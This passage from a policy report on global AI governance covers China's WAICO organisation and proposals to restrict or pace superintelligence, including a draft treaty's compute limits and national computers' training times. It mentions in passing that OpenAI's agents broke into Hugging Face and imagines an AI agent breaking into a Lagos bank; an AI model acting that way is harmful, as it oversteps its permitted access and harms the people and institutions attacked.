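Magliveras goes further and suggests that WAICO could produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that these might become central to a UN instrument drafted by the Scientific Panel. This seems unlikely, because the functions he lists for WAICO are about alignment and consensus, and the Panel may not even recommend policy.

### Who joined and who stayed away

Another eight states signed within about two weeks: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Adding them to the regional breakdown in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives this picture, with China counted in Asia:

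| Region | 16 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 13 |
| Asia | 13 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 4 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 37 |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of WAICO, leaving 155 UN members outside. WAICO has reached some governments that the earlier groups missed. Only six African countries were in any of the seven initiatives the UN advisory body examined, so at least seven of WAICO's 13 African signatories were among the 118 countries in none of them. South Africa's science minister, Blade Nzimande, signed in Shanghai, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. South Africa had not signed the Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi declarations.

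Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Iran and Sudan had few options other than WAICO, since all six were in the embargoed tier of the American chip rule of January 2025. But Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are also members, so WAICO is not made up only of sanctioned states. All three signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

Neither the United States nor any EU member state joined. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but many of the governments that attended did not sign. India, which had joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition in February, is also notably absent from the named signatories.

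### Open-source AI for BRICS

At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, Xi invited the group's members to join WAICO (Stan, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS*, 2026). At least seven of the eleven members had already joined. He also proposed a BRICS initiative on using AI in industry (Hindustan Times, *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics*, 2026).

The next day he promised that China would lead the creation of an "open-source zone for artificial intelligence" for the group, in the words of Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). He also said China would support joint work on large language models and run training courses. Caixin's *Xi Jinping Proposes Five Initiatives* (2026) gives the Chinese term for the zone as *zhuanqu*, which often means a dedicated section of a website. So the zone may be little more than a useful, inexpensive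 section of a Chinese platform where BRICS developers can find models and documentation.

The other four proposals were about industry and trade. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists a partnership between special economic zones, a cloud platform for digital skills, help with smart factories and their standards, and an alliance of engineers with mutual recognition of professional standards. A country that accepted all four would probably buy more Chinese equipment, because its engineers and factories would already be set up to use it.

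Stan concludes that the pitch "did not carry the room", since the summit's joint declaration omitted it and asked only for cooperation on access to AI resources, with safeguards. However, the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi announced the open-source zone. The omission is better evidence of how the leaders received his invitation to WAICO, which he had made that Saturday.

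India had its own reasons to be cautious about the offer. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) described it as a reminder of why Delhi prefers a path between Washington and Beijing. Jagran's *China Will Give BRICS Open-Source AI* (2026), a Hindi report, described the proposal as an answer to Trump's restrictions and noted that India had not yet responded.

### What a partner receives

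China's clearest promise is the 5,000 training places that Xi offered in July. They come to 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each member of the Group of 77. Eight trained officials a year could change how a ministry works in Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, but would make little difference in Nigeria.

Open-weight models are the most valuable part of the offer, and they are already available. A university in Addis Ababa, for example, can download Kimi K2.7 without joining WAICO or asking Beijing for anything. Access to the models therefore depends very little on diplomacy, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing them whether or not Ethiopia votes with China at the UN.

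China's offer on data centres is strong in everything except processors. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* argues that China can build power plants, grids and data centres faster than most democracies, and that it dominates the supply of solar modules and batteries. That fits the African demand for reliable power. But American restrictions on advanced chips still hurt China, and it must supply its own large AI industry first.

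There is little evidence of what China has delivered, and there seems to be no public count of the people it has trained under these plans or the computing power it has supplied abroad. Basu names two cooperation centres, one for BRICS that China set up in Shanghai in January 2025 and another with Laos. China has proposed more with ASEAN, the African Union and Latin America, according to Policy Circle. It is also one of more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN network on capacity building (Global Issues' *Guterres*). The 5,000 places run until 2031, so it is too early to judge China on that figure. The ten programmes promised for 2025 are a fairer test, and a list of who attended and what they did afterwards would help to show whether China delivered them.

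Other donors have set a low standard. The UN's proposed global fund could not yet receive contributions, and the $60 billion African fund had no known contributions. American officials were offering a full set of American technology to countries they trusted. A government that wants a course for its regulators and a free model to adapt can get both from China now, without first signing a declaration against strict regulation. This is the best argument for accepting China's offer, and it holds whatever Beijing's motives are.

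*What Do Global South Countries Need from AI Governance?* (2026), by two scholars at China Agricultural University, offers a useful standard for judging such help. Writing in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, they argue that governments should not rely on buying technology. They want cooperation to leave behind local data, people who can maintain the systems, and officials who can assess risks and explain who is responsible. For example, they say farming tools trained mainly on data from large farms may fail to recognise smallholders' crops and soils. They don't accuse any Chinese project of falling short, but a ready-made system would fail to meet their standard whether it was Chinese or American.

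### What China gains

The 38 signatories hold just under a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, which would matter in a close vote on AI governance if they voted together. So far China has not needed them, because its 2024 resolution imposed no obligations and so attracted far more co-sponsors.

China probably has more to gain from standards and markets. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the spread of Chinese regulatory standards makes it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American firms to compete. If a ministry writes its testing rules with Chinese advisers, a Chinese model is likely to pass with less paperwork. Their main concern is the American position, though. An American company's loss doesn't necessarily hurt Laos, which may simply get a cheaper product. Laos has a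 problem only if the standard later makes it hard to switch suppliers.

How much a partner depends on China varies with the help it accepts. Someone who attends a course in Shanghai has no obligations afterwards, but users of open models depend on the developer for new versions. According to Stan's headline, Beijing was weighing curbs on China's own models even as Xi promoted them to BRICS. Such curbs could leave a health service with an ageing model while frontier models continued to improve.

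Physical infrastructure creates the strongest dependence. Basu writes that Huawei and other Chinese companies occupy critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use and regulate the technology. He also mentions allegations that the equipment contains backdoors for spying. In the best-known case, Le Monde reported in 2018 that data had been copied every night from the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters to servers in Shanghai. China and the AU's leadership denied it. Basu adds that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives, so a finance minister may knowingly accept the risk.

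The criticism that countries partnering with China replace one dependence with another is therefore strong for data centres and cloud services, moderate for standards, and weak for open models. A Chinese-run cloud service could disappear as suddenly as Fable 5 did. A government with enough skilled staff can reduce that risk by running Chinese open-weight models on machines it controls.

### China's own barriers

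China presents all this as the opposite of American policy. At the Security Council on 24 November 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked states to avoid "erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries are severely under-represented and that governance is too fragmented. The complaint about representation is well supported, but the one about fragmentation is odd in an article that celebrates a new organisation outside the UN.

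China also uses technological barriers when they serve its interests. Since 2020 it has required a licence to export certain recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app shows its users. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in chips and magnets. The rule closely resembled the American one on foreign-made chips. Beijing suspended it a month later as part of a truce with Washington, so it was partly a bargaining tool, but it would also have applied to factories in other countries, such as Vietnam.

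The other difficulty is censorship. China blocks many foreign websites at home, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules don't apply to a chatbot in Lusaka, but the Chinese model it runs on may still have been trained to follow them. Basu warns that a Chinese model might automatically censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever someone uses it.

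Open weights let developers correct a model's omissions by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to answer questions it had been avoiding. But that took engineers and money, and the countries that most need help with capacity are the least likely to have them. They would also need to notice the omissions, and it is easier to notice that a model avoids a question about Tiananmen Square than that a school history tool leaves out strikes. Some governments might not want the omissions corrected anyway. Basu observes that states including India and Indonesia already block content or shut down the internet, mostly for domestic reasons and without copying China.

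### How recipients see the offer

Most of the available praise comes from officials or state media, who have reasons to be polite. SB News' *Development under control*, from the Belarusian state press, welcomed WAICO as a step towards controlling AI fairly "for human safety". In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, hoped for rules that also reflect the interests of countries still building their digital capacity. Six RCC members signed the agreement.

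At the Shanghai conference, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy, and that Mongolia was ready to develop AI "through cooperation with other countries, including China" (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). His order of priorities is close to India's and the African Union's. The word "including" matters because Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, has long looked for partners beyond both.

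Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push or its proposed institutions, even though they used Chinese products and attended the seminars. The signatures in July made part of that judgement out of date. The rest is probably still right, since joining an organisation that cannot compel its members does not commit a government to China's views on state control. Basu thinks many of these countries also see value in human rights safeguards and will deal with China, the EU and the United States as it suits them.

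Indonesia, for example, signed the Bletchley Declaration, joined WAICO at the start, and belongs to BRICS, but its data centres still depend on American export licences for advanced chips. WAICO cannot supply those chips, and Indonesia would still need the licences if it left.

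## What a superintelligence restriction would require

Most of the complaints so far concern who tests existing AI, who can buy the chips it runs on, and whom the US government can cut off. A superintelligence restriction, meaning any international rule that forbids, delays or licenses building superintelligence, would deal with AI that does not exist yet. No such rule was in force in early December 2026, but researchers, companies and governments had proposed several. These proposals would require very different things of a country like Kenya, which has no frontier developer to restrain.

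### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published the shortest proposal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and there is "strong public buy-in".

The ban would apply equally to everyone, and no company could get a licence to continue. A country without frontier developers would give up only the option of building superintelligence later. It could keep using ordinary AI tools, which the institute wants to encourage.

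The Statement names nobody to inspect laboratories or decide when the two conditions hold, and it does not define "public". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the institute's poll of Americans found 64% support for the ban and 5% for the status quo. If American opinion and a consensus among scientists, many of them in two countries, were enough, superintelligence could become legal without anyone consulting voters in a country such as Nigeria. The organisers mainly wanted to show how many people oppose a race, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out a voting procedure, but a government would need one before it could sign.

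### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full legal text for a ban on superintelligence that would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

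The treaty would mainly limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither below 10²². These limits are low enough to prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

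A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, partly by tracing supply chains and electricity use. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on them will eventually reduce the number of inspections.

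The treaty would also restrict research that makes general models more capable, because the other limits would otherwise stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today after a little over four years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. To enforce the research restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. A computer scientist in Nairobi would lose the right to publish some kinds of work, even if nobody in Kenya had the chips to apply it.

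Every member would obey the same limits, and American and Chinese companies would have to stop by far the most work. Control of the treaty would be much less equal, because an Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could admit others, most likely states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want changes to require agreement from as few parties as possible, so that the rules can adapt quickly. Under that design, two governments could lower the limits for everyone without the consent of countries such as India or Malawi.

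A country could not avoid the restrictions by staying out of the agreement. Members would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members and could impose sanctions on any state that worked towards superintelligence. If that failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work.

Scher and colleagues justify this reach by estimating how long a narrower pause would last. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Countries without frontier developers therefore also have some bargaining power, because any of them could host a laboratory that wanted to escape the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. However, they present these offers as inducements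 to participate, which countries could not rely on as they could on treaty rights.

The conditions for lifting the ban are not yet settled, and whoever negotiates them will largely decide the ban's purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest several years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), agreement on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They say world leaders may also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power first.

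### When the limit reaches a national computer

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable average during training. At that rate, a thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they would perform 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the level at which the draft treaty forbids training.

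A thousand chips is very little for a leading American company. The 100,000 that xAI had in Memphis could do the same work in about seven hours. For most developing countries, however, a thousand would be a major public investment. The same arithmetic gives these times for computers in India and Africa:

| Computer | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (forbidden above this) |
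|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the most allowed without monitoring | 18 days | 5 years |
| Toubkal, Morocco | 37 days | 10 years |
| AIRAWAT, India | 34 hours | 4.6 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Cassava's planned centre, South Africa | 2.3 hours | 10 days |
| Sarvam AI's allocation, India | 1.7 hours | 7 days |

Toubkal, at a Moroccan university, was Africa's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2021. It uses ordinary processors, so its figures are based on its measured speed of 3.15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. AIRAWAT, an Indian government machine in Pune, had 656 Nvidia A100s in 2023. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as fast as the H100. Cassava Technologies, a private company, announced plans in 2025 for about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, which are assumed in the table to match the H100. Also in 2025, the IndiaAI Mission chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build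 a national language model, with the use of 4,096 H100s for six months.

The treaty would have stopped India from making full use of Sarvam's chip allocation. If the company had used all its chips to train one model for six months, it would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the limit. It could still have trained a smaller model with approval.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one. Training requires roughly six operations per parameter per token of text (a word or part of one). Further training an open model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Swahili would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). That is 5% of the approval threshold, provided inspectors count only the new training. The cheap local adaptation that the UN's Scientific Panel recommended in November could mostly continue.

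The hardware limit would affect many more countries. A standard server holds eight H100s, so a university would have to let in inspectors once it bought its third server. By the treaty's measure, AIRAWAT has about 13 times the permitted number of chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI divided its money equally, each vulnerable country would get at least $11 million. At the 2025 price, that would buy about 350 H100s, more than 20 times the limit.

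Inspection is much milder than a ban, and inspected computers could still run models for clinics and schools. But a health ministry would have to give inspectors access to the computers that hold its patients' data, under rules its government had little part in making.

Negotiators could set the limits higher. Sarvam would need almost two years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, and no public computer in Africa would come close. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous.

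The longer governments wait, the more computers in developing countries an effective limit will have to cover. The proposed limits were thought sufficient if governments adopted them in November 2025. If efficiency triples each year, the same protection a year later would require a ceiling of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which AIRAWAT could reach in under seven weeks. Even that ceiling may be too high, because Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer.

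### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace frontier AI development would allow training and technical progress to continue and would not forbid superintelligence. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

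Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI carries out. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

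*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls on China.

Under this plan, a country without frontier developers would have nothing to stop and no inspectors at its universities, but it would also have little influence. As a democracy, a country such as Ghana belongs in the second step, but nearly all the companies that would negotiate there are American. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Keeping that lead may be necessary to win support in Washington, but it means the countries now behind would stay behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry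 should not set its own pace, especially as Anthropic was winning the race when its head asked everyone to slow down. Embedded evaluators partly address this concern about self-regulation, but they don't give outsiders a say in the pace.

Amodei offered other countries more at the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, notification of serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify promises about them. If "states" includes those without a frontier laboratory, Kenya could check for itself whether American companies were keeping their promises, though nobody has yet explained how it would get access to the models.

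At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them. "The race is not a law of nature", he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing is stricter than pacing because a company would need permission before going ahead. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, worried more about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted wider use of open-source AI, which is hard to combine with licensing because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

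In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further than Amodei in one respect, by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they envisage raising the limits in steps as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Laboratories would stop at each step until they could show that their safeguards were good enough.

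They suggest measuring the steps with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI leaves it to "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without saying whose society.

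Anthropic's chief scientist replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that perplexity alone could support a limit. Perplexity is measured after a model's first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems, so the score misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the score, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

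A limit of this kind has one clear advantage for poorer countries over the draft treaty's. AIRAWAT could run continuously without breaking it, because a machine of that size is very unlikely to produce a model that predicts text as well as the leading laboratories' best models. The disadvantage is that inspectors can't measure a model until it partly exists, whereas they can count chips before training starts. Governments could combine the two by using a high compute limit to choose which projects to watch and capability tests to decide which to stop.

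### What governments have proposed

The main government texts are weaker. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reported Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If governments took this principle literally, they would have to forbid any superintelligence that people could not control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. But the Compact is only a plan and does not yet specify a limit, an inspector or a penalty.

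Choosing the G20 benefits some developing countries. Six members of the Group of 77 belong to it (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa), as do China and the African Union. They could help write the text, which they could not do at a G7 summit. Countries outside the G20, such as Bangladesh and Peru, would have to rely on others to speak for them.

Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States on the day Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews'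 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise match closely. The American name refers to AI of every kind and does not mean that the two countries have started negotiating about superintelligence.

The arrangement has no inspectors and forbids nothing, so Chinese and American laboratories can carry on as before. It places no obligations on other countries, but its published wording gives them no right to information either. If a Chinese or American AI agent broke into a bank in Lagos, Washington and Beijing could discuss it over the new channel without telling Nigeria. Still, the two governments would need a channel like this before they could verify a more ambitious agreement, and only they could make the draft treaty work.

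### Four designs

The proposals fall into four designs, though some combine features of more than one.

| Design | Who may keep building | Who decides | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between two powers | Whoever the United States and China allow | The two governments | The US–China dialogue, if it grew into a treaty |
| Club that licenses existing developers | Companies that pass the tests | Leading companies and their governments | Amodei, OpenAI |
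| Equal ban on all | Nobody | Unspecified | Statement on Superintelligence |
| Equal ban with shared benefits | Nobody, but all have access to permitted AI | All members, or their representatives | None in full |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues belongs in two rows because its limits are an equal ban, while its Executive Council is a deal between two powers. This is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to stop superintelligence quickly, since the two countries with the most to give up would be unlikely to accept a vote equal to Dominica's. It also means equality under the rules would last only as long as both powers wanted it to. For example, they could agree to exempt a joint project, and the other members could not block it.

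A club requires the least of poor countries. Hassabis's American standards body would fit this design too, since any laboratory could enter the US market by passing its tests. The drawback is that a newcomer that caught up, such as an Indian company reaching the frontier in 2030, would face tests its competitors had helped to write, and perhaps a queue for approval. A club also does not rule out superintelligence, so membership would not protect a government that considers it too dangerous to build at all.

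A ban that stopped everyone at the same point would be less fair in practice than it appears. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, along with most of the chips. Countries that now depend on those models would continue to do so, and would lose the chance to train a rival of the same size. But a freeze would end the part of the race that widens the gap between these countries and the leaders. Open models could also become a better long-term foundation, because proprietary models would no longer keep pulling further ahead.

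The fourth design would have to include at least guaranteed access to permitted models and computing power, money to use them, and a vote on when the ban ends. The other proposals leave these out or only hint at them. Scher and colleagues would offer access as an inducement, and the globally monitored project they imagine at the end of the ban could share its results. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report recommends a UN-centred framework that treats prevention of major risks and equality in developing AI as parts of the same system, though it addresses governance in general rather than a ban.

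However, sharing benefits conflicts with verification. More inspectors are needed when more places have chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of hardware makes monitoring harder. Negotiators could keep the chips in a few monitored centres and let every member use them remotely. A ministry in Lusaka would have the computing power it needed, but whoever ran the centre could cut off its access. To be worth more than the assurances India reported in June 2026, the treaty would have to forbid cut-offs except for a proven violation, and let someone other than the host government decide whether a violation had occurred.

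## How developing countries would read such a restriction

There is little direct evidence of how governments would react to a superintelligence restriction, and most of it comes from two weeks in September 2026. BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, and the UN General Assembly and Security Council discussed AI in New York on 22 and 23 September. Amodei and Altman had both called for slower AI development by then, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), so governments had a real proposal to accept or reject, but most did neither.

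### What governments said in September 2026

Zhu (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that the leaders recognised in their declaration that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. The copy in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) also reaffirms the UN's central role and calls for developing countries to participate more in global decision-making, though both passages concern international institutions in general. Mithun MK (2026) writes in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that the leaders acknowledged AI's risks and wanted safety alongside wider access, but offered no restraint on frontier development.

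The omission is weak evidence that BRICS governments oppose a limit. Judging by The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026), their foreign ministers had described AI in much the same terms in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four months before Amodei's appeal. BRICS works by consensus, and its eleven governments may not have wanted to renegotiate familiar wording just before a summit.

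AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count measures attention rather than support for regulation, and presumably includes the speech in which Donald Trump said his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closer to criticising the race itself. He accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted governments to regulate those companies and AI, but he does not seem to have suggested limiting how capable AI may become.

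On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that developing countries must be more than "mere users" of technology that others design. She also objected that they were given norms they had too little part in creating, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Her position could count for or against a restriction. A treaty that stopped Congolese researchers from building anything ambitious would keep the country a user, but it would meet her objection about norms if her government had helped to write it.

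Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, made the strongest case by an African government for acting early. He said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But he warned against too much regulation as well as too little. He was particularly concerned about cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and does not seem to have mentioned superintelligence.

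China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against powerful states using AI for "digital hegemony". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of his speech, he also said that every country may choose its own AI technology and that exclusive "small circles" harm the development of small and medium-sized states. He supported better regulation and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and wanted humans to keep the final decision over military uses. The summary contains no call for a pause or a limit on AI capability.

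Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls. France, which had called the meeting, said AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them. That comes close to endorsing restraint, but Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly a day earlier that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models.

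### The debate in India about slowing down

Indian commentators have discussed restraint more openly than the Indian government has. MK, writing in the newspaper The Pioneer, wants India to open talks with the United States and China on a temporary slowdown that outsiders can verify. Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, and governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. MK thinks India should ask in return for wider access to AI, public-interest computing and systems in local languages, because a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

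In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar describes both superintelligence and its concentration in two countries as dangers. (Ahimsa is the principle of non-violence associated with Gandhi.) He suggests that Indian regulations should set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight requirements above each one. Biosafety rules do something similar for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Kumar also wants the IndiaAI Mission to invest in testing so that India can enforce the thresholds.

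Indian regulations could stop a company from offering a model in India, but not from training it in California. The regulations would get their force from the size of the Indian market, and a company might finish a dangerous system before it applied to sell it there. MK's thresholds could also cover training, but only if the United States and China agreed to them.

According to CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), other analysts think the subject is less urgent for India than wider AI adoption and its consequences, because the country is not yet advancing the frontier of AI development. This ranking is reasonable, but it is compatible with support for a ban. A country that mainly wants to use AI loses little when others stop building more powerful systems, provided that existing tools stay available and keep getting cheaper. Hindustan Times' opinion article *The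 door is open* (2026) treats safety as an opportunity and urges the government to set an example for other emerging economies.

None of this is official policy. MK points out that the Modi government has not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

India, Brazil, China, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia, the African Union and the Group of 77 do not appear to have taken a public position for or against a superintelligence restriction. Pakistan seems to have gone furthest among developing countries, by supporting slower development as long as it does not become gatekeeping. The African and Asian governments that joined the 21-country appeal asked for stronger oversight but not a ban. Only the United States has clearly refused a restriction, but without its support one could not succeed for now, even if every developing country wanted it.

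### Five tests

Governments have said much more about AI governance in general than about a restriction of this kind. Their demands suggest that they would probably judge one by five tests: a voice in drafting, a right to peaceful use, shared benefits, equal burdens, and UN authority.

Kayikwamba Wagner's objection to norms made elsewhere is a demand for a voice in drafting them. BRICS foreign ministers had asked for meaningful participation by developing countries a year earlier, at a meeting that India chaired, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). Even Altman accepted part of the principle when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. He wanted democratic processes and accountable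 governments to shape those decisions, but that could leave them almost entirely to the American government.

The right to peaceful use comes mainly from the BRICS summit of July 2025. According to D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian organisers, leaders declared there that all countries, whatever their stage of economic development, have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI. An unlimited right to develop AI would rule out any ban, so negotiators would have to define where permitted AI ends. This is difficult because the same computers can train both permitted and banned AI, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The leaders' statement also requires AI governance to operate under national regulatory frameworks and respect sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in a national data centre.

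Existing commitments to share the benefits of AI are broadly worded and weak. The declaration from India's AI summit endorses widely shared benefits only as a voluntary principle, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The Group of 77 has asked more concretely for financing and technology transfer. A restriction would probably have to guarantee some access or money to meet developing countries' demand for shared benefits, since a general promise would add little to what their governments already have.

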